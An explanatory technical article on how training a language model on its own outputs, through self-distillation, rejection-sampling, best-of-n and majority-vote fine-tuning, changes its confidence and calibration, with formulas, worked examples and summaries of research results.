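# How self-distillation and rejection-sampling fine-tuning change a model's confidence and calibration

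## What are confidence, calibration and training on a model's own outputs?

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on outputs that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced. It has long been used in image classification and is now routine for language models. A developer samples thousands of answers from a model, keeps some or all of them, and fine-tunes the same model on them, which means training it further on a set of examples smaller than its original training set. Developers do this mostly to save money, since human-written solutions are expensive and a model's own solutions are nearly free. Also, for many questions, nobody has a correct answer to train on.

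Such training changes both a model's answers and its *confidence*, which is the probability it assigns to each output. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Retraining can make calibration worse without changing accuracy, so that the model makes as many mistakes as before but assigns them higher probability. An accuracy score doesn't show this change because it is based only on the number of right answers, not on the probabilities assigned to them.

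Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured a case of this in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers without checking whether they were right, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Confidence, which the researchers had first adjusted to match accuracy, ended 4.9 percentage points too high. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence (120 questions), accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%, or from about 16 mistakes to about 24. The effect is modest and the model is small, but anyone who used its confidence to decide which answers to check by hand would have been worse off after the training, and the overall accuracy figures would not have shown this.

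### Logits, temperature and entropy

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label, and a language model does the same for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These raw scores are *logits*. The *softmax* function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*, which is 1 by default. For example, if four options have logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.61 at $T=1$. At $T=2$ the probabilities flatten and the top option gets 0.43; at $T=0.5$ they sharpen and it gets 0.85. The same option ranks first each time, so temperature has no effect on accuracy when the model always gives its top answer. Developers set the temperature to make sampled text more or less varied. Researchers also fit a temperature after training to correct a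 model's confidence.

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

In the example, the entropy is 1.05 at $T=1$, 1.29 at $T=2$ and 0.51 at $T=0.5$. The maximum is 1.39, when all four options are equally likely. Entropy does not depend on which answer is right, so low entropy by itself does not make a model overconfident.

Most training minimises *cross-entropy*, $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, where $q$ is the target distribution and $p$ is the model's output distribution. A *soft target* spreads probability over several outcomes, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that distribution, including its uncertainty. A *hard target* puts all the probability on one label or sampled text $y$, so the loss reduces to $-\ln p_y$ and keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1.

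### Scoring confidence

The usual measures need two numbers for each of $N$ answers: the confidence $c_i$, and a mark $z_i$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

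The *Brier score* is a mean squared error, and *log loss* punishes confident mistakes much harder:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

(This formula is for answers scored as right or wrong. For a classifier with many labels, log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the true label. This is the same as cross-entropy on a hard target.) Lower is better for all three.

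*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are ten answers from an imaginary model:

| Answer | Confidence | Right? |
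|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes |
| 3 | 0.96 | yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | no |
| 5 | 0.94 | yes |
| 6 | 0.88 | yes |
| 7 | 0.87 | no |
| 8 | 0.86 | no |
| 9 | 0.85 | no |
| 10 | 0.84 | no |

The ranking is excellent. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of them, so AUROC is 0.92. But the confidences are far too high, averaging 0.91 when accuracy is 0.5. With bins of width 0.1, answers 1 to 5 average 0.96 with 80% right, and answers 6 to 10 average 0.86 with 20% right, so ECE is 0.41. The Brier score is 0.38 and the log loss is 1.10. A model that gave every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25 and 0.69, so this model does worse on both measures despite its excellent ranking.

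Subtracting 0.41 from every confidence would make the mean match accuracy and leave AUROC at 0.92. ECE would still be 0.25, because the first five answers would have a confidence of 0.55 with 80% right, and the last five 0.45 with 20% right. Matching mean confidence to accuracy is therefore a weaker property than calibration. A perfect ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful either. A model that gives 50% to every answer has an ECE of zero here, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help pick out the answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the Brier score avoids this problem, since only the true probabilities minimise it.

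Accuracy also affects these scores. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, its ECE is $|a-q|$. At $q = 0.9$, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts ECE from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the confidence hasn't changed. Self-training often raises accuracy, so a lower ECE afterwards is weak evidence that the model's confidence has improved.

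A model's initial calibration can also obscure the effect of self-training. Before any self-training, the Qwen model of Sumit and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.963 on questions it got right 57.3% of the time. Its confidence could hardly rise further, and raw ECE rose by only 0.015 over the five rounds. Any change that lowered confidence would have looked like an improvement, whether or not it was useful. The researchers therefore calibrated the original model first, with a temperature of about 10.5, and kept that temperature fixed afterwards. *Calibration drift* is how much the gap between mean confidence and accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) changes from such a calibrated start. The 4.9 points reported above are a drift of +0.049.

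### Overconfident networks since 2017

Much of the modern concern with overconfident networks goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for LeNet, a much older, shallower and less accurate network. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weak regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, though the researchers did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

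Their explanation is based on the hard target. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing the probabilities of the labels closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the same images rose, so the network's accuracy improved as its probabilities got worse.

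Guo and colleagues fitted a single temperature on held-out labelled images, which reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Nearly all of the error was therefore in the overall scale of the network's confidence. Whether this also holds for a language model after self-training has to be tested separately, because a temperature can correct overall overconfidence but generally can't correct a bad ranking.

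### Four ways to read a language model's confidence

An image classifier's largest softmax probability is the obvious measure of its confidence. For a language model, which writes text, researchers measure confidence in at least four ways.

The measure most similar to a classifier's probability is the **probability of an option letter**. The prompt shows a question with lettered choices, and the researcher reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated in this format, but that replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. For free-text answers, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the answer's tokens, usually averaged so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length.

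**Agreement among samples** also works for free text. The researcher asks the same question many times and measures the share of samples that give the most common answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer, so the samples must be grouped by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question. They used another language model to group the samples, except in the simpler mathematics formats.

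A **stated number** is a percentage the model writes when prompted for one. It is the only one of the four that an ordinary chatbot user is likely to see.

Finally, **P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to "True" when a researcher shows it a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues found this poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, with typical values close to 50%. Adding worked examples made it much better calibrated, as did showing the model several other answers it had sampled.

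These readings can disagree about the same answer, and the disagreements are large. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. After the bare question, the average token confidence was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, it was 0.732. So the same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set under one prompt, and overconfident in all 20 under the other. The ranking changed too: AUROC for token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated number stayed at 0.702. A researcher could conclude that either reading ranks answers better, depending on a choice of prompt that many papers do not even report. (How one estimates ECE mattered far less, by 0.005 to 0.027.)

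No single measure of a model's confidence is best in every case. On a test of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that a True/False self-check gave Phi-2 a lower ECE than the average likelihood of the answer did (0.080 against 0.134), but for Qwen-1.5B the likelihood gave the lower ECE (0.119 against 0.275). On 50 hard science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement among samples correlated best with correctness, but the model's stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. Fifty questions are too few for either difference to mean much.

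Part of the reason is that the readings measure different things. Token probability depends on wording as well as content. Agreement among samples doesn't depend on wording, but it does depend on how the model reaches its answer. P(True) measures the model's judgement of a finished answer, which is affected by who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and chat models give higher confidence to the answer when it appears as their own. Fine-tuning on sampled answers directly changes token probabilities, but it doesn't train the confidence number the model states, which may or may not change with them.

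How well calibrated current language models are depends mainly on their stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly. Models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained on human-style preferences between answers. Base models were *under*confident when they wrote out their steps on school mathematics before answering, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

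Developers of leading models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The 2023 report on GPT-4 included a calibration result.

### The procedures and how they differ

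Self-training covers several quite different procedures.

In **soft-target self-distillation**, a trained model (the teacher) assigns a probability to every label for each training example, and a second model of the same architecture (the student) learns to match those probabilities. For example, if the teacher assigns an image a probability of 80% for "cat" and 15% for "lynx", the student is trained to predict the same probabilities.

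In **rejection-sampling fine-tuning**, the developer samples several outputs for each prompt and discards those that fail a test, such as solutions with a wrong final answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rest as if they were ordinary training text.

**Best-of-n distillation** replaces the pass-or-fail test with a score, often from a separate model trained to rate answers. It selects the highest-scoring of $n$ samples and trains a model to produce an answer of that quality in a single sample.

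**Majority-vote self-training** doesn't require known correct answers. The developer samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and trains the model to produce it.

**On-policy self-distillation** uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees extra information $c$, such as a worked solution, and it assigns probabilities to every possible next token along the student's own text. In the version of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the student minimises

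$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's distribution, $\pi$ is the teacher's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In practice, the researchers got their best results with the two distributions swapped. The extra information can help the teacher a great deal. On a test of choosing the correct software tool for a request, the model solved 42% of cases without a demonstration and all of them with one.

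These procedures differ in the kind of target, the rule that selects the data, and the number of rounds. The table also has a row for plain fine-tuning on unfiltered answers, the procedure used in the Qwen experiment.

| Procedure | Target | What selects the data | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-target self-distillation | soft | nothing; all examples stay in | one, sometimes a chain of students |
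| Plain fine-tuning on own answers | hard | nothing | one or many |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | hard | a test, usually of correctness | one or several |
| Best-of-n distillation | hard in its simplest form | the highest score among n samples | usually one |
| Majority-vote self-training | hard | agreement among the model's own samples | usually many |
| On-policy self-distillation | soft, token by token | nothing; extra information shapes the target | continuous |

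Many hard labels for the same question can together approximate a soft one. A single sampled answer doesn't show how likely the model was to produce it. As training data, an answer that had a 60% chance looks the same as one that had a 99% chance. But across thirty samples of the same question, the proportions of different answers do reflect the model's uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues used this when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. If 20 of 30 sampled answers were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which approximated a soft label. A selection rule changes these proportions because it decides which samples the model is trained on.

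The number of rounds matters because each round's model generates the next round's data, so a small shift can compound. On-policy self-distillation has no separate rounds, because the student generates new answers throughout training. In the main setup of Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the target also changes as the student learns.

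## How does selecting outputs change the distribution a model learns?

Plain fine-tuning on a model's own answers is the natural baseline for the other procedures, because in its purest form it should leave the model's probabilities where they were. Suppose a developer draws exact samples from the model, discards none of them, and takes one small training step. Training on a sampled output $y$ moves the weights $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Averaged over the model's own samples, that gradient is zero:

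$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The last steps hold because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are.

When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the changes to each answer's logit cancel on average. A step on a sampled answer raises that answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. If a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it samples C 20% of the time, and each of those samples raises C's logit by 0.8 units. The other 80% of samples each lower it by 0.2. The average increase and decrease are both 0.16, so C's logit doesn't change on average. The same is true for A and B.

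This claim applies only to the average update, as Sumit and colleagues point out. A finite batch will contain too many As or too many Cs by chance, and the optimiser adds noise, so a real model's probabilities will change slightly. But these changes won't systematically make it more confident. If self-training does sharpen a model, the developer must have broken a condition of the argument by selecting among the outputs, altering the sampling, or fitting the same outputs more than once. In the Qwen experiment, where nobody selected outputs, the researchers attribute the drift to truncated sampling and to fitting each answer twice.

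Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, fine-tuned models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, using one unfiltered solution per problem. This approximates a baseline without selection. Average accuracy on four tests went from 36.2% to 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.4% to 50.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. When they drew 16 solutions per problem and kept a correct one, accuracy rose to 38.5% and 52.6%. These results are consistent with selection causing the improvement, but they reveal little about confidence. They come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a model could have put much more probability on those tokens without changing any of its answers.

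### Truncated sampling and repeated fitting

Developers rarely sample from a model's exact distribution. They commonly use *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the model above would never output C, and a student trained on enough of its samples would learn probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The effect also reinforces itself. At a threshold of 0.95, any token that already has 95% probability becomes certain in the training data, and a sharper model assigns that much probability to a token more often.

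Sampling at a temperature other than 1 has a similar effect. The training data then follow $p^{1/T}$, rescaled to sum to one, and the student learns that distribution as its new default.

The argument also fails, for a different reason, when a model trains repeatedly on the same samples. One training step on a sampled answer A raises A's probability. Training next on a fresh sample from the updated model could raise or lower that probability, with an average change of zero, but training on the old sample again can only raise it. With one sampled answer per prompt and enough training, a model that can recognise the prompt will end up giving that answer a probability near 1, however unlikely it was at first.

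None of this has to make a model worse at its task. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the same model on the rest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the share that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every sampling temperature they tried, so changing the temperature could not reproduce the gain.

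Their explanation is that code mixes two kinds of position. At some, only one token is right, and many wrong tokens share a little probability. At others, several continuations are reasonable. Sampling at a high temperature with truncation removes the unlikely tokens and evens out the probabilities of the rest. A model trained on these samples therefore becomes more precise where only one token is right and stays varied where several are reasonable. Consistent with this, the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%.

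Zhang and colleagues also varied the training temperature and the test-time temperature separately. Without truncation, performance depended mostly on the product of the two, as expected if the student has absorbed the training temperature into its weights. The best product was about 1.2. Unfiltered training data can therefore sharpen or flatten a model's distribution, depending on the sampling settings. The researchers did not measure calibration, and a training temperature of 2 could easily have left the model underconfident.

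### Ten prompts a model cannot tell apart

A small example with invented numbers can isolate the effect of selection. A model cannot tell ten prompts apart, so it gives every prompt the same probabilities of 0.5 for answer A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. A is correct for five of the prompts, B for three and C for two, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It can't do better than answering A every time with 50% confidence unless it learns to tell the prompts apart.

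Now the developer samples each prompt equally often and **keeps every correct sample**. The five A-prompts yield correct samples at a rate of 0.5, the three B-prompts at 0.3 and the two C-prompts at 0.2. The kept data are in the ratio

$$5 \times 0.5 \;:\; 3 \times 0.3 \;:\; 2 \times 0.2 \;=\; 2.5 : 0.9 : 0.4$$

which gives shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. These are the squares of the original probabilities, rescaled. Every example in the training set is correct, and the model that fits it is overconfident: it gives A 66% confidence and is right half the time.

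The overconfidence comes from double counting. If $f_y$ is the fraction of prompts to which $y$ is the right answer, the filter produces data in proportion to $f_y\,p_y$. A calibrated model's $p$ already matches $f$, so the filter applies the same information a second time, and another round would apply it a third time. If the model had started with a probability of one third on each answer, the same filter would have given exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one round would have made it calibrated. So a correctness filter doesn't always cause overconfidence. It moves probability towards answers that are often right, and whether it moves too much depends on the model's starting probabilities. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be underconfident on school mathematics could have become better calibrated through such a filter.

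Keeping only one correct sample per solved prompt removes most of the problem. If the model gives a prompt's correct answer with probability $p$, the chance of solving that prompt within $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. With four tries, this chance is 0.94, 0.76 and 0.59 for the three kinds of prompt, and their shares of the kept data are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. With 16 tries, as in the filtered runs of Ji and colleagues, the shares are 0.503, 0.301 and 0.196. In the limit of many tries, every prompt is solved and contributes its correct answer once, so the training set is the same as one with true labels.

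Real prompts can be much harder than these. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts will include a correct solution only 15% of the time, so hard problems will still be scarce in the data.

**Majority vote** is the extreme case. With enough samples per prompt, A wins the vote on all ten prompts, so A is the answer in every training example. The model learns to give A a probability of 1, but it is still right half the time.

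The table lists these results and adds one case discussed below, in which the developer keeps the sample, out of four, to which the model assigns the highest probability. In every row, the model is 50% accurate when it always gives its top answer.

| Rule for the training data | A | B | C | Confidence in A minus accuracy | Accuracy of one random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 38% |
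| Every correct sample | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | +0.16 | 42% |
| One correct sample per solved prompt, 4 tries | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 | +0.08 | 40% |
| One correct sample per solved prompt, 16 tries | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.003 | 38% |
| Most likely of 4 samples | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 | +0.44 | 49% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | 50% |

The last column matters for reading published results. Many papers report the accuracy of a randomly sampled answer, and in this example that number improves exactly as the model becomes more overconfident. Nothing has taught the model to distinguish the prompts. It has only stopped giving B and C as often. The cost shows up when a user can make several attempts: the chance that at least one of four samples is right falls from 81% for the starting model to 76% after training on every correct sample, and to 50% after the majority vote. (The programming models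 of Zhang and colleagues improved more over five attempts than over one, so simple sharpening can't be the whole story there.)

Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards involves the same choice about counting. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that summing the gradients of all correct samples and dividing by the total number of samples improves the average *pass rate*, the probability that a sampled answer is right. Dividing by the number of correct samples instead gives an estimate that approaches the gradient of the average log-probability of being right as the number of samples grows. *ANCORA* (2026) states that, for a finite number of samples, this second estimate equals the log-probability gradient multiplied by $1-(1-p)^k$, the same factor as in the four-tries case.

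In the ten-prompt example, the pass rate is highest when the model always answers A, while the average log-probability of the right answer is highest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A is the top answer under both objectives, so either works here for a developer who wants only the best single answer, but only the log-probability objective leaves the model's confidence meaningful.

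All of this assumes that the model generalises across the ten prompts and does not memorise them. If it could learn each prompt separately, the number of copies of each answer would no longer matter. Training only on correct samples would then teach the model to give the right answer to each solved prompt with a probability near 1, and its confidence on those prompts would be justified. Majority voting would be as bad as before, because the model would memorise A for the five prompts where A is wrong. The effect on new prompts is harder to predict, but the model may also give probabilities near 1 on questions it has never memorised, as the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues did.

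Training several times on one unfiltered answer per prompt sharpens a model only to the extent that it memorises which answer goes with which prompt. Without memorisation, the answers to many similar prompts average out to roughly the original distribution. Selecting outputs sharpens that pooled distribution directly, even without memorisation. Real models presumably fall between full memorisation and none, and memorise more when the dataset is small and training makes many passes over it.

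### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n selection uses a score, or *reward*, in place of a correctness test. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, so, when no two outputs have the same score,

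$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

If the score is the model's own likelihood, A ranks first, B second and C third in the ten-prompt example. With $n=4$, the probability of A becomes $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.94$, that of B becomes $0.5^4 - 0.2^4 = 0.06$ and that of C becomes $0.2^4 = 0.002$. Selecting from four samples therefore raises the model's confidence in A from 50% to 94%, even though the score contains no information about which answers are right.

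Researchers often describe how far best-of-n selection moves a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original distribution. For years they used the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr) \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before selection. The bound is close to exact when the same output almost never appears twice among the $n$ samples, as with long texts, but it is loose for short answers. One example is a fair coin with heads as the better outcome. Selection can at most put all the probability on heads, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the ten-prompt example with $n=4$, the bound is 0.64 and the true divergence is 0.48.

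The bound grows slowly, to 1.84 at $n=16$ and 5.91 at $n=1000$, which is one reason best-of-n is known for improving a model without changing it much. But a small divergence can accompany a large calibration error. In the example, a divergence of 0.48 corresponds to 44 points of overconfidence. The bound depends only on $n$, so it is the same whether the score tracks the truth or is unrelated to it.

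The divergence can be much larger in the other direction, from the original model to the selected one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \ln n$, which is 12.2 at $n=16$. The two directions differ because best-of-n selection makes low-scoring outputs very unlikely. The worst output is selected only if all $n$ samples are that output.

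### Methods that distil best-of-n

Distillation avoids drawing $n$ samples for every user request, and in 2024 several groups published ways to do it. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) tested the obvious method, fine-tuning on the winning samples, in a task where a small model wrote positive film reviews. It found that this gave a poor trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. The paper's method, vBoN, uses samples from the student to minimise the KL divergence from the student to the best-of-n distribution. vBoN produced half of the best trade-offs among the trained models compared, though ordinary best-of-n sampling, without any training, still did better.

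*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Fine-tuning on winners pushes the student to cover the whole best-of-n distribution, which can leave it too spread out. The divergence used in vBoN pushes the student to concentrate on outputs that are likely under that distribution, which can make its entropy collapse. On a summarisation task, an equal mixture of the two objectives came close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures.

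The BOND paper also shows that applying best-of-$n$ selection twice, the second time to the distribution produced by the first, is the same as choosing the best of $n^2$ from the original. Its iterative version therefore uses a small $n$, such as 2, and updates the reference model as the student improves. Ten exact rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1024, so the total selection can be strong even when $n$ is small in each round.

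*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) presents a method that trains on the best sample and on the contrast between the best and the worst. It also proves that best-of-n has essentially the highest possible win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that best-of-n needs or to understand its limits. *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up the iterative version, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reviews results on over-optimisation, which show that if the score has a fixed amount of error, a large enough $n$ will select for that error. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe selection at answer time and fine-tuning as two ways to reach the same target, with the extra compute used either on every request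 or once during training.

All of these methods train a model toward a distribution more concentrated on high-scoring outputs. None of them was designed to preserve calibration, and the more closely a student matches this target distribution, the more of the target's overconfidence it will reproduce.

### The sharpening mechanism

A model that selects outputs using its own likelihood gets no new information from outside, but this selection can still help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation, the sharpening mechanism, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding its most probable response may require searching an enormous number of texts. If the most probable responses also tend to be good, the model has useful knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom reveals, and training can make those responses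 easier to produce without adding any knowledge.

The score is a *self-reward*, meaning any score computed from the model alone. Most of the theory uses the log-probability of the whole response, $r(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. The simplest algorithm, SFT-Sharpening (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), is a form of best-of-n distillation. It samples $n$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes on the kept responses.

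A second algorithm uses reinforcement learning to maximise the expected self-reward minus a penalty $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any reward, the optimum of that objective is the starting distribution tilted towards high rewards:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\bigl(r(y \mid x)/\beta\bigr)$$

Putting in the log-probability as the reward gives

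$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\cdot \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power is what a temperature does, with $1/T = 1 + 1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the optimum is the square of the starting distribution, which is a temperature of 0.5. In the ten-prompt example this gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 again. A smaller penalty sharpens more, and as $\beta$ approaches zero all the probability goes to the most likely response. (For comparison, choosing the most likely of four samples gives A about as much probability as a temperature of 0.18 would.)

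Rejection sampling can produce exactly the same distribution. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates the standard result that if you accept each sample with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the accepted samples follow the tilted optimum. With log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$, that means accepting every A, 60% of the Bs and 40% of the Cs, because B is 60% as probable as A and C is 40% as probable.

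A filter that uses true answers and one that uses none produce the same squared distribution here only because the example starts from a calibrated model, in which the fraction of prompts an answer solves equals its probability. Suppose the model is wrong about the group, and A is right for only two of the ten prompts, B for three and C for five. Keeping every correct sample now gives 0.34 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.34 for C, so a correctness filter can correct a mistaken belief, in this case by lowering the confidence in A towards its true rate of 0.2. Selection by likelihood still raises A to 0.66, because without true answers it can only reinforce what the model already believes.

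For long outputs, it matters that the squaring applies to whole texts rather than single tokens. Suppose a model starts its response with X 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so that each complete text has a probability of 0.06. The other 40% of the time, it starts with Y, which has only one continuation. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 raises X to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts lowers X to 18%, because the single Y text is far more probable than any one of the X texts. If all ten X texts express the same answer in different words, likelihood selection has shifted the model away from the answer it originally gave most often. Selecting by agreement among samples, grouped by meaning, would avoid this problem.

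How many samples does sharpening take? Huang and colleagues show that it depends on *coverage*, or how much probability the starting model already gives its most likely response $y^\star(x)$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ is 2 in the ten-prompt example, and a million for a long solution whose most likely wording has a probability of one in a million. To sharpen the model on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, SFT-Sharpening needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ samples per prompt, because it can't select a response that never appears among the samples. The researchers prove that in the worst case, no algorithm that only samples responses and observes their probabilities can avoid this dependence on coverage. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid it for some classes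 of model, and a looser definition of sharpening that accepts nearly optimal responses weakens the requirement.

By their definition, sharpening succeeds if the model gives its original most likely response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on nearly all prompts, whether or not that response is right. In the ten-prompt example, a perfectly sharpened model is certain of A and wrong half the time. The researchers also prove that once a response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding will find it. Sharpening beyond that point leaves the greedy answer unchanged and can only raise the model's confidence in it.

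The experiments test whether likelihood is a useful guide for choosing responses. They used 50 responses per prompt from several models, including GPT-3.5 and small open models from the Phi, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks were mostly mathematics, logic and science, usually with 256 questions each. Choosing the most likely response beat choosing a random sample for every pair of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were more mixed. Each model improved on at least one task, and each task improved for at least one model. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes made the answers worse, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative or because the most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

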